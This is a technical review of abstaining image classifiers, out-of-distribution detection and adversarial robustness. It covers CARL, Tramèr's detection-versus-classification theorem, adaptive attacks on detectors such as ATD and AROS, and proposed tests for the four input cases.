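Both losses reward abstaining on a perturbed image as much as labelling it correctly. The second is also lower when the model commits to one of these options than when it splits the probability between them.

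Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with a training example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.6. A classifier that must always answer can't resist every attack, because the attacker can move either example to any point between 0.4 and 0.6. CARL can answer A below 0.4, answer B above 0.6 and abstain in between. The training loss therefore favours abstaining between the classes, but it doesn't constrain CARL's output at 50. CARL wasn't trained on noise either, so its behaviour there depends on how the network extrapolates.

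The abstentions may come from the drift that Kang and colleagues described towards a constant prediction, one that ignores the image. With ten equally common classes, the first loss and a weight of 1/2, the best constant prediction gives "abstain" a probability of 0.26 and each class 0.074. "Abstain" is also its most likely output in every other setting Laidlaw and Feizi used. A network whose features are weak on noise would then abstain. But weak features also make the class logits nearly equal, which puts the input close to the boundaries between classes in feature space. Unfamiliarity and closeness to the boundary would then have the same cause.

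Another possibility is that the network learned to abstain when an image contains irregular pixel patterns. The attacks used in training change many pixels by small amounts in such patterns, and uniform noise is full of them. CARL would then reject noise because it resembles the changes made by those attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi didn't test either explanation.

### The noise results

The next table gives all the CIFAR-10 results, in percent. Real images are unperturbed test images.

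| Classifier | Real images rejected | Real images mislabelled | Noise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin rule, 4/255 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 94.0 |
| Margin rule, 8/255 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 100.0 |
| CARL, first loss, weight 1/2 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 0.0 |
| CARL, first loss, weight 1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| CARL, first loss, weight 2 | 41.3 | 0.5 | 99.7 |
| CARL, first loss, weight 4 | 45.3 | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| CARL, second loss, weight 1/4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 100.0 |
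| CARL, second loss, weight 1/3 | 27.3 | 3.0 | 100.0 |
| CARL, second loss, weight 1/2 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |
| CARL, second loss, weight 1 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 100.0 |

The fairest comparison is between classifiers that reject the same share of real images, since a classifier that abstains more often is likely to reject more noise too. When both rejected about 30 percent of real images, CARL rejected all the noise and the margin rule rejected 94.0 percent of it. The margin rule uses only closeness to the boundary, yet it produced nearly all of the effect that Laidlaw and Feizi offer as evidence of another reason for abstaining.

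CARL's one better result came with the second loss and a weight of 1/4, when it rejected all the noise and only 16.8 percent of real images. There is no noise figure for the margin rule at such a low rejection rate on real images, but it would probably reject less than 94 percent of the noise.

The network that rejected no noise also abstained least on real images. By the calculation above, its best constant prediction is to abstain, so its output on noise can't have drifted all the way to that prediction. A network may treat such similar noise images all alike, which would make the jump from 0 to 100 percent between weights of 1/2 and 1 less surprising. If so, the eight CARL rows are closer to eight observations than to thousands, and the network abstained in seven of them.

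On MNIST, CARL rejected all the noise at every setting and abstained much less on real digits. The table shows some of the results in percent.

| Classifier | Real digits rejected | Real digits mislabelled | Noise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin rule, 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 90.2 |
| Margin rule, 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 98.3 |
| Margin rule, 0.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 96.2 |
| CARL, second loss, weight 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
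| CARL, second loss, weight 4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 100.0 |

Laidlaw and Feizi report six CARL settings for MNIST, but the rows for the first loss with weights of 4 and 16 have the same number in every column, including the results of all six attacks. One of the rows is probably a copying error.

### How close the noise was to a boundary

The margin rule rejects an image only when its search finds a boundary within the threshold. So at least 94.0 percent of the CIFAR-10 noise was within 4/255 of a boundary of the adversarially trained network, and all of it was within 8/255. Only 30.1 percent of the real images were within 4/255, and 47.7 percent were within 8/255.

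These figures show that the margin can help detect this noise. A detector that ranked images by the measured margin would have an AUROC of at least 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.95 on MNIST. The margin may help partly because adversarial training keeps the boundary away from training images but not from noise.

Most of the noise was therefore both unfamiliar and close to a boundary, at least for the adversarially trained network, so the high rejection rates alone don't support Laidlaw and Feizi's claim.

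Their MNIST figures do contain better support, although they don't point it out. The margin rule rejects inputs with measured margins between 0.1 and 0.2 at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.1. From the difference in its rejection rates, these inputs make up 2.4 percent of digits and about 8.1 percent of noise images. With the second loss and a weight of 1, CARL rejected all the noise but only 0.2 percent of all digits. Even if every digit it rejected were in this range, it would have rejected only about a tenth of the digits there, compared with all the noise images with similar margins.

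On MNIST, then, closeness to the adversarially trained network's boundary doesn't explain what CARL rejects. But CARL is a separate network with its own class boundaries, and the noise may be closer to those than the digits are. The same calculation provides little evidence on CIFAR-10, because every CARL network that rejected the noise also rejected so many real images that it could have rejected most of those with margins similar to the noise's.

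The measurements also seem imperfect. On MNIST, the share of noise that the margin rule rejected fell from 98.3 to 96.2 percent when the threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.3. On the same images, an exact rule would reject at least as many at 0.3, because any image within 0.2 of a boundary is also within 0.3 of it. Laidlaw and Feizi may have drawn new noise for each threshold, but if they used 1,000 images each time, chance would produce a drop this large only about once in 500 tries. More likely, the search missed some boundaries at the larger threshold. Such misses make noise look farther from the boundary than it is, so they don't weaken the finding that most of it was close.

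A more serious problem is that the type of noise is unknown. The noise images in the CIFAR-10 experiment could have been uniform noise, the high-contrast Gaussian noise in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, or something else. Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests showed that a network's response can change a lot from one kind of noise to another, so we can't tell whether CARL would also reject smoothed noise or shuffled photographs.

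### Distance to the boundary as a sign of unfamiliarity

Other researchers have used closeness to the boundary to detect unfamiliar inputs. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured it between features, in the network's last layer before the logits. If the classifier picks class $k$, the distance to the boundary with another class $c$ is approximately

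$$d_c = \frac{z_k - z_c}{\lVert w_k - w_c \rVert}$$

where $z$ are the logits and $w$ the weights that produce them from the features. If one logit leads another by 4 and the two classes' weights differ by 2, the distance is 2. The formula is exact for the nearest boundary and can only underestimate the others. It adds almost nothing to the time the network needs for a CIFAR-10 image (0.53 milliseconds), whereas finding the distance by repeated search took 992 milliseconds.

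Liu and Qin averaged each image's distances to the decision boundaries with all the other classes. Unfamiliar images tended to have smaller averages than ordinary ones, but the two groups overlapped. One cause is that the distance to the boundaries grows as features move away from the average of the training data, so an unfamiliar image with extreme features can have as large an average distance as an ordinary one. They therefore divided the average distance to the boundaries by the features' distance from the training average. The table gives the AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

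| Score | iNaturalist | SUN (scenery) | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the boundaries | 0.905 | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| Distance from the training average | 0.478 | 0.586 | 0.590 | 0.419 |
| First divided by second | 0.937 | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.921 |

Most of the score's performance here comes from distance to the boundaries, and distance from the training average is close to useless by itself. This is good evidence that unfamiliar photographs tend to lie near boundaries in feature space, even in a network without adversarial training. But dividing one distance by the other doesn't remove the problem of inputs far beyond the training data. In the one-dimensional example, the boundary and the training average are both at 0, so the two distances are equal and the score is 1 both at $x = 2$ and at the jammed sensor's reading of $x = 5$.

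The average distance also differs from the margin, which depends only on the nearest boundary. For example, a photograph halfway between a cat and a dog might have distances of 0.1, 6 and 7 to the boundaries with three other classes, while an unfamiliar image might have distances of 2, 2.5 and 3. The photograph has the smaller margin, but the unfamiliar image has the smaller average, 2.5 against 4.4. Liu and Qin found that detection improved as they included more classes in the average. An unfamiliar image may therefore be moderately close to many boundaries, while an ambiguous one is very close to one or two. Liang and colleagues' LogitGap uses the same idea without dividing by the weights.

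Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, replaced the formula with counterfactuals, which are nearby points that the network assigns to another class. On a CIFAR-10 network, one version of their method had an AUROC of 0.987 for house numbers, compared with 0.929 for Liu and Qin's score, but it did worse for scenery (0.868 against 0.920). They found the counterfactuals with nearest-neighbour methods, which start from existing examples, so the distance may also reflect where the training data lie and is weaker evidence about the boundary alone.

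*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) presents PRO, a method closer to the margin rule. PRO makes small changes to an image to reduce the network's confidence, and uses the lowest confidence it finds as the score. The margin rule instead checks whether the label changes within a small distance. Under PRO's changes, confidence usually fell further on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones.

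PRO helped most with images that resemble the training data. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted from 53.1 to 38.2 percent. MNIST digits look much less like CIFAR-10 photographs, but PRO raised the share of them accepted from 23.6 to 28.7 percent, and from 19.7 to 27.8 percent with a network chosen for its robustness. Apparently, the network's confidence on some very unfamiliar images withstands small changes at least as well as its confidence on ordinary images.

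On ImageNet the benefit mostly disappeared, because confidence on ordinary images also fell more when there were more classes. Chen, Yeh and colleagues also didn't directly test Laidlaw and Feizi's kind of network. They describe their robust networks as adversarially trained, but chose them mainly for resistance to corruptions such as blur.

Other work from 2025 generates unfamiliar examples near a boundary, but not always the boundary between known classes. *BOOD* (2025) picks the training features that an attack can push into another class in the fewest steps, and uses them to create artificial outliers. It assumes that useful outliers lie near class boundaries, but doesn't show that real outliers do. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one example, an image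 generator gradually replaces a panda with background objects such as bamboo. The resulting image may be close to that boundary but far from any point where the classifier would change its label.

### A test that would separate the reasons

An experimenter can separate the two reasons only by comparing familiar and unfamiliar inputs that have the same margin. The table shows what each view predicts for a classifier such as CARL, using example margins.

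| Inputs | If only closeness matters | If unfamiliarity also matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, margin 2/255 | often rejected | often rejected |
| Unfamiliar, margin 2/255 | rejected as often as ordinary ones | rejected at least as often |
| Ordinary, margin 12/255 | rarely rejected | rarely rejected |
| Unfamiliar, margin 12/255 | rarely rejected | often rejected |

The last row matters most, but the 2019 noise images provide no CIFAR-10 examples for it, because none of them had a margin above 8/255. More than half of the 10,000 ordinary test images are farther than 8/255 from a boundary.

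One way to find unfamiliar images with large margins is to sample many kinds and keep those that are far from every boundary. Good candidates include the brightened noise on which Hein and colleagues' networks were very confident, and MNIST digits shown to a CIFAR-10 network. Deliberately changing a noise image to increase its margin would be quicker, but it would produce adversarial noise, and CARL might reject the image because of the changes rather than because it is noise.

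Tests should use several kinds of noise and report the results for each separately. Krumpl and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 25 synthetic types, including uniform, Gaussian and smoothed noise, shuffled pixels, blobs and stripes. Even simple images need separate tests, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some detectors reject most single-colour images but fail completely on black ones. Smoothed noise would also help test whether the "abstain" output responds to static. If it does, CARL should reject uniform noise much more often than smoothed noise with the same margin.

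The margins must be measured on the classifier under test. For CARL, one can ignore the "abstain" output, take the most likely of the ten classes at every point, and measure the distance to the nearest point where that class changes. Training does little to constrain how the ten classes are ranked where "abstain" is the most likely output, so the boundaries there may be somewhat arbitrary. Repeating the measurement with a separate adversarially trained network would show whether this affects the result.

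Large margins are also harder to establish than small ones, because an attack can miss a nearby boundary. The experimenter should therefore run several strong attacks from many starting points and discard any image on which an attack succeeds. *BOOD* measures distance by the number of steps an attack needs, which would be good enough for a first selection. Mixed-integer programming can find the nearest boundary exactly in a small ReLU network, but it quickly becomes too slow as networks grow.

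Every classifier should reject the same share of ordinary images, perhaps 5 percent. For the margin rule, the experimenter only has to choose the threshold. Changing CARL's weight would change the whole network, so it is better to train one network and abstain when the "abstain" logit exceeds the highest class logit by a set amount, which may be negative. The experimenter can then adjust that amount until the network rejects the chosen share. Matching the images by Liu and Qin's distance would also help, because an image can be far from a boundary in pixels and close to one in features.

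Ten training runs with different random starting weights would be more informative than ten times as many noise images of one kind. If CARL consistently rejected unfamiliar images much more often than ordinary ones with the same margins, across several kinds of noise, closeness to the boundary couldn't explain the difference. If the rates were about equal, no second explanation would be needed. If the search found hardly any unfamiliar images with large margins, the margin rule would be enough to reject those kinds of input for that network, whatever the reason for CARL's abstentions.

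## Whether adversarial examples can be separated from other out-of-distribution inputs

Noise can reach a classifier by accident, whereas someone makes an adversarial example by searching for a small change that causes an error. Laidlaw and Feizi nevertheless describe adversarial examples, like noise, as far from the training distribution. If they are right, one detector for unfamiliar inputs might catch both. Otherwise, a system needs a separate defence against each, and we can infer little about how it handles attacks from a test on noise.

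### Two senses of "far"

An input can be far from the training data, meaning that it takes a large change to turn it into a real photograph. It can also be improbable, meaning that the training distribution hardly ever produces anything like it. Noise is both far and improbable, while an adversarial example is close to the training data but may still be very improbable.

A CIFAR-10-sized image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of about 1.7. By the earlier estimate, two unrelated photographs are about 19.6 apart. An adversarial example is therefore far closer to its original than two photographs usually are to each other.

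Such a small change can still be improbable. Suppose photographs of one scene differ only in camera noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each value. The log density then typically varies by about 40 between photographs. Changing every value by 8/255 lowers it by about 15,000 on average, because thousands of small deviations add up. A detector that used the true density would easily detect the change.

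If the photographs also vary in brightness, the attacker can instead darken the whole image slightly, which produces another ordinary photograph. If the classifier wrongly puts its boundary between the two, the darker image is an adversarial example that is neither distant nor improbable, so no measure of unfamiliarity will detect it.

Hein and colleagues distinguish the two senses. They expect adversarial examples to be OOD because these typically lie off the set of realistic images, "even though their distance to the true distribution is small". Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead describe both kinds of input as far from the training distribution, "statistically or adversarially". That wording, like Laidlaw and Feizi's, is defensible only if "far" refers to probability. The difference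 matters because results about distance don't apply to adversarial examples. The ReLU theorem, for example, concerns inputs at a great distance, so it doesn't explain why networks are confident on adversarial examples.

### Four cases

The table shows what an abstaining classifier should do with real and unfamiliar inputs, depending on whether someone has deliberately altered them.

| Input | Unaltered | Altered deliberately |
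|---|---|---|
| Real | answer, unless the input is ambiguous | answer correctly or abstain |
| Unfamiliar | abstain | abstain |

An adversarial example is a real input that someone has altered. Someone can also alter an unfamiliar input, as with adversarial noise or a picture of an unknown animal adjusted until the classifier accepts it as a dog.

An attacker who alters an in-distribution input may want either a wrong answer or the needless abstention that Chen and colleagues warn about. If the input is out-of-distribution, the attacker only wants the model to answer, since any answer is a mistake.

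### The case for one detector

Lee and colleagues proposed a single score for detecting both out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples. They argued that softmax confidence can be high for abnormal inputs that lie far from the decision boundary, and that the network's features describe such inputs better. Their score is a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances computed at several layers of the network. Before computing the distance at each layer, they change the input slightly in the direction that reduces that distance, which helps separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

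The score outperformed earlier detectors on both tasks. With CIFAR-100 as ordinary data and a threshold that accepted 95 percent of it, the score rejected 90.9 percent of scenery photographs from the LSUN collection. ODIN, a detector based on adjusted softmax confidence, rejected 45.6 percent. With CIFAR-10 and the same acceptance rate, the score rejected 95.8 percent of the adversarial examples made by CW, a strong attack, compared with 82.9 percent for the best earlier detector. A version tuned on one simple attack also detected examples from three attacks that were more complex.

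This is reasonable evidence that standard attacks leave traces in the features and that one kind of distance can detect them. But the traces may have little to do with unfamiliar content. For both LSUN photographs and adversarial examples from the DeepFool attack, the distance often worked better at the early layers, which respond to simple patterns, than at the last one. Lee and colleagues used validation examples to choose the weight of each layer, so detectors for the two tasks can use the same distance with different weights.

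The attacks in these tests are designed to find changes that fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can also look for changes that keep the feature distance small.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already tested ten detectors from seven papers against such attackers. All ten failed. Five made the classifier no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the successful adversarial examples still looked just like the original images.

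One of these detectors gave the network an extra class for adversarial examples, much like CARL's "abstain" class. On MNIST it detected 98.5 percent of the adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. When the attacker did know, every attack succeeded, with changes only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. CARL should be harder to defeat in this way, because its training keeps searching for new adversarial examples that get past both the classes and the "abstain" output.

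A detector may still be useful against attackers who don't know about it. But Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples came from the particular attacks those researchers had used.

Hein and colleagues' networks show how different the two detection tasks can be. Their ACET method trains a network to have low confidence on noise and altered noise, without using adversarial examples. The table gives the AUROCs for ranking inputs by confidence.

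| Training data | Noise, ACET | Adversarial examples, ordinary training | Adversarial examples, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.358 | 0.692 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.034 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.267 |

The values for ordinary training are so low because these networks are more confident on adversarial examples than on real images. ACET helped on every dataset, which Hein and colleagues found somewhat unexpected because the training only lowers confidence far from the real images. But networks that detected noise perfectly ranged from fairly good to very poor at detecting adversarial examples.

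The CIFAR-10 AUROC of 0.512 is close to chance, but it combines two very different groups of adversarial examples. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of ordinary images, the ACET network rejects 41 percent of the adversarial examples. The AUROC implies that the network is more confident on the other 59 percent than on ordinary images in about four out of five comparisons.

These attacks could change each value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and by up to 0.1 on the three colour datasets, which is about three times the 8/255 that Laidlaw and Feizi allowed. Smaller changes may be harder to detect because they leave an image closer to its original, where ACET has to stay confident.

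### Tramèr's theorem

These failures don't rule out a better detector, but Tramèr (2022) gave a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that any detector robust to changes up to a distance $e$ can be converted into a classifier that never abstains and is robust to changes up to $e/2$.

A detector here is a classifier that may abstain. It is robust on a real input $x$ at distance $e$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $e$ of $x$, either gives the right label or abstains. A classifier that never abstains is robust on $x$ at distance $e/2$ if it gives the right label to every version within $e/2$ of $x$.

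The new classifier receives a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$ and runs the detector on it. If the detector answers, the classifier returns that answer. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for another input $x'$ on which the detector answers. It returns the label of $x'$, or guesses if there is no such input.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $e$, and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $e/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. If the detector answers on $\hat{x}$, the answer is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $e$ of $x$. If it abstains, the search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector answers on $x$. The search may find some other input $x'$ instead, but then

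$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e$$

so the detector's answer on $x'$ is right too. The classifier is therefore robust at $e/2$ on every input on which the detector is robust at $e$. It also makes no more errors on unaltered inputs than the detector does, if abstentions count as errors.

The reverse also holds. Start with a classifier that is robust on $x$ at distance $e/2$, and build a detector that answers on $\hat{x}$ only if every input within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ gets the same label. On $x$ itself all those labels agree, so the detector answers correctly. Now let the attacker move $x$ by up to $e$. The midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is within $e/2$ of both. Because it is within $e/2$ of $x$, it has the right label. Because it is also within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$, the detector can answer on $\hat{x}$ only if the common label is the right one.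 (Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint to exist. One always does for the norms that researchers use on images.)

This detector is Laidlaw and Feizi's margin rule with the threshold $g$ set to half the attack radius $e$. Their theorem gives the same result at this threshold. The natural error and the bound on the adversarial error both equal $F(e/2)$, the share of inputs on which the base classifier isn't robust at $e/2$. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, this share was about 36.4 percent.

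### The comparison with error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the construction with codes that protect messages against damage. The simplest such code repeats every digit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. It can detect up to two errors in each group of three but correct only one. If one or two digits flip, the result is neither 000 nor 111, so the receiver knows there was an error. The receiver can repair a single flip by choosing the nearer valid string, which turns 010 back into 000. This fails after two flips, because 000 becomes a string such as 011, which is nearer to 111.

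In the analogy with error-correcting codes, a real image corresponds to a valid string and an adversarial example to a corrupted one. The detector only has to detect the corruption, while Tramèr's classifier corrects it by searching for a nearby image that the detector accepts. This correction works for perturbations up to half as large as those the detector can detect.

Comparing a message with two valid strings is easy, but searching all the images within $e/2$ for one that a deep network accepts is intractable. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good detector even if every practical classifier fails. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but not on new ones, and his construction uses no more data than the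 detector did. The argument is plausible but unproven, since it rests on experience with current methods.

The factor of two also matters in practice. In Tramèr's comparison, one of the best CIFAR-10 classifiers was right on about 59 percent of images under changes of up to 10/255 and on 44 percent under changes of up to 13/255. The theorem implies that a detector built from this classifier is robust on 59 percent of images under changes of up to 20/255. Without abstaining, the classifier would be robust to changes of that size on fewer than 44 percent of images. However, the detector might answer correctly on only 59 percent of unaltered images.

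### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each, he added the classifier's ordinary error rate, the share of real images that the detector rejected and the share of adversarial examples that it missed. Subtracting the sum from 100 percent gives a minimum for the detector's robust accuracy. He compared this minimum with the highest robust accuracy known for a classifier at half the distance.

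A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had error rates of 5, 20 and 19 percent for changes of up to 4 in straight-line distance, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56 percent. By the theorem, some classifier must then be 56 percent accurate for changes of up to 2. The most accurate one Tramèr knew of reached 10 percent. Raghuram and colleagues also reported good results on MNIST for changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could usually replace a 3 with a real 8.

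For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. Lee and colleagues' detector, one of the 12, implied an accuracy of at least 81 percent for changes of up to 20/255, while the best classifier reached 59 percent for changes up to half that size. The other two detectors passed the check, but that doesn't show that they work.

In most cases the likely explanation is that the researchers tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their results as worst-case estimates. This is harsh on researchers who only meant to detect particular known attacks, but a system that faces real attackers needs a worst-case estimate.

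Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 percent for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37 percent for changes of up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the classifier had 33 percent and the detector had 32 percent.

Laidlaw and Feizi's results also pass the check. One CARL network had a natural error of 35.6 percent, so its robust accuracy for changes of up to 8/255 can't exceed 64.4 percent. That is well below the 79 percent that Tramèr gives for the best classifier at 4/255.

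### Why the theorem doesn't limit the detection of noise

Tramèr's definition of robustness covers only real inputs and altered versions within a distance $e$ of them. Uniform noise is farther than that from every real input. Only about 6 percent of its pixel values are within 8/255 of the corresponding values in a given photograph, whereas an adversarial example must be that close in every value.

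One can therefore change a detector's output on noise without affecting its robustness in Tramèr's sense. If any detector is modified to abstain on everything further than $e$ from all real images, it will reject practically all uniform noise but handle adversarial examples exactly as well as before. This is why ACET can get perfect results on noise and poor results on adversarial examples, and why CARL's abstentions on noise are not evidence of robustness to attack.

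The theorem doesn't forbid robust detection of altered noise either. Changing every value by up to 8/255 can bring a noise image at most 1.7 closer to a photograph. Lowering the earlier pixel-distance detector's limit from 15 to 13 would therefore make it reject practically all altered noise, whatever the attacker did, though it would still be useless for new photographs. It is hard to find a score that accepts new photographs and still can't change much when the input changes slightly.

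### Unfamiliar inputs altered to look familiar

The scores that work best on unaltered inputs lack this stability. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked many detectors with changes of up to 8/255 chosen to shift the detector's score. They altered ordinary images to score as unfamiliar, outside images to score as familiar, or both. The next table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ordinary data, averaged over eight outside datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs of birds.

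| Detector | No attack | Ordinary images altered | Outside images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarially trained network, Mahalanobis distance | 0.771 | 0.429 | 0.527 | 0.232 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

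The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance detects outside images almost perfectly when there is no attack. When the attacker alters both the ordinary and the outside images, its AUROC is zero, which means that it ranks practically every outside image as more familiar than every ordinary one. The distance here uses only the last layer's features, unlike Lee and colleagues' full method, but the result is still strong evidence that a feature distance alone gives no protection against attack.

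Altering both kinds of image is an especially hard test because it effectively doubles how far the attacker can push the two groups towards each other. It also assumes that the attacker controls every input. Someone who submits forged documents to a scanner controls only the forgeries, so the column for altered outside images would be more relevant to that case. The transformer also does badly in that column, scoring 0.172 with confidence and 0.495 with the Mahalanobis distance.

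Ordinary adversarial training helps only partly, because it doesn't use out-of-distribution images. ALOE combines adversarial training with outlier exposure and perturbs the out-of-distribution images too. Its original tests allowed perturbations of only up to 1/255. When the limit was 8/255 and the attacker altered only the out-of-distribution images, ALOE did barely better than chance.

A detector can resist attacks that alter outside images and still fail completely against attacks that alter ordinary ones. The ATOM method was designed with only the first kind of attack in mind. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, its AUROC was 0.728 when the attacker altered the outside images but 0.089 when the attacker altered the ordinary images, so an attacker could have made it reject almost any ordinary image.

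Attacks on the label are also a poor test of the detector. For a method called OSAD, attacking the label reduced the classifier's accuracy to 41.9 percent but left the detector's AUROC at 0.813. Attacking the detector's score reduced the AUROC to 0.544 and left the accuracy at 77.7 percent. The original evaluation of OSAD used only attacks on the label.

### When a detector can ignore small changes

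A simple condition shows when a detector could reject unfamiliar inputs and treat altered real inputs like their originals. Suppose the detector's score for unfamiliarity changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. Every ordinary input has a score of at most $a$, and every unfamiliar one has a score of at least $b$. An attacker who can move inputs by $e$ can raise an ordinary score to at most $a + Le$ and lower an unfamiliar one to no less than $b - Le$. If

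$$b - a > 2Le$$

then a threshold between these two values is right in all four cases. For example, if ordinary scores go up to 1, unfamiliar ones start at 2 and an attack can change a score by 0.3, any threshold between 1.3 and 1.7 works. If an attack can change a score by 0.6, no threshold can withstand attacks on both sides.

A detector that meets this condition accepts adversarial examples because it can't distinguish them from their originals. This is acceptable if the classifier behind it handles them, through adversarial training or the margin rule. This arrangement would also avoid some of the needless abstentions that concern Chen and colleagues, since a small change would never cause the detector to reject a real image.

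The condition is much easier to meet for noise than for photographs of new classes, which may have scores close to those of ordinary images. If an unfamiliar image and an ordinary one are less than $2e$ apart, an attacker can turn both into the same image, so no detector can be right about both.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found this conflict in a two-dimensional example. Training on altered in-distribution points moved the detector's boundary away from those points, and training on altered out-of-distribution points moved it back. They conclude that robustness to altered in-distribution inputs may conflict with robustness to altered out-of-distribution inputs.

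### Detectors that withstand attacks better

Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own detector, ATD, uses features from an adversarially trained network. A second network generates artificial features that resemble those of real images, and a discriminator learns to tell the two apart. The discriminator also trains on outside images (photographs of food), and both these and the ordinary images are perturbed during training. Replacing the adversarially trained network with an ordinary one lowered the AUROC from 0.693 to 0.029 when both kinds of image were perturbed. Keeping the adversarially trained network but leaving perturbed images out of the discriminator's training gave 0.511. Most of the improvement therefore depends on features that change little when the image changes slightly.

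The average of 0.693 includes results on outside images as different from CIFAR-10 as handwritten digits. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tested ATD with CIFAR-100 as the outside data and found an AUROC of only 0.371 under attack.

The detector AROS also starts with adversarially trained features. It fits a bell curve to the features of each class and samples artificial out-of-distribution features from regions where the curve is very low, so it needs no out-of-distribution images. Each feature vector then passes through a layer that gradually moves it toward a resting point. Training encourages these resting points to be stable, so a slightly displaced vector ends up where the original would have. A final layer keeps the resting points of ordinary and out-of-distribution features apart.

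The next table gives some results when both kinds of image are altered, by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The brackets give the AUROC without an attack. RODEO is another detector that trains on outside images.

| Ordinary and outside data | ALOE | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.161 (0.788) | 0.371 (0.820) | 0.378 (0.756) | 0.801 (0.882) |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.266 (0.835) | 0.390 (0.879) | 0.382 (0.830) | 0.864 (0.930) |
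| ImageNet, Textures | 0.218 (0.762) | 0.157 (0.742) | 0.194 (0.713) | 0.692 (0.783) |

If these figures hold up, AROS is a large improvement. Most of the improvement seems to come from the part of the training that encourages stability. Without that part, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was 0.176 under attack.

These results call for caution because they are Mirzaei and Mathis's own, and many earlier defences looked strong until someone else attacked them. A layer that shrinks small displacements may also shrink the slopes that an attack follows, which would hinder the attack's search without making the detector safer. Mirzaei and Mathis did try several attacks, and the strongest lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 only to 0.764.

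AROS isn't certified either, although it builds on stability theorems. The loss penalises violations of the stability condition only at the features used in training, and the theorems don't specify how large a displacement the layer will undo. So AROS isn't guaranteed to withstand changes of 8/255.

Even random changes to an image can defeat a detector. When Mirzaei and Mathis added random noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, AROS scored an AUROC of 0.843, while eight other detectors fell to between 0.545 and 0.604, though some of them had scored above 0.9 on clean images. Noise from a slightly faulty camera could therefore do much of the damage of an attack.

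### Tests for the four cases

Good results in one of the four cases don't guarantee good results in another, so an abstaining system needs a test for each.

| Input | What to test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real, unaltered | new images from the training distribution, with and without random camera noise | a wrong answer or a needless abstention |
| Real, altered | attacks that aim for a wrong answer, and separate attacks that aim for an abstention | a wrong answer, or an abstention after a very small change |
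| Unfamiliar, unaltered | several kinds of noise, near OOD and far OOD, reported separately | any answer |
| Unfamiliar, altered | attacks on the abstention rule that start from noise, near OOD and far OOD | any answer |

For a shifted image that still shows a known class, a correct answer shouldn't count as a failure.

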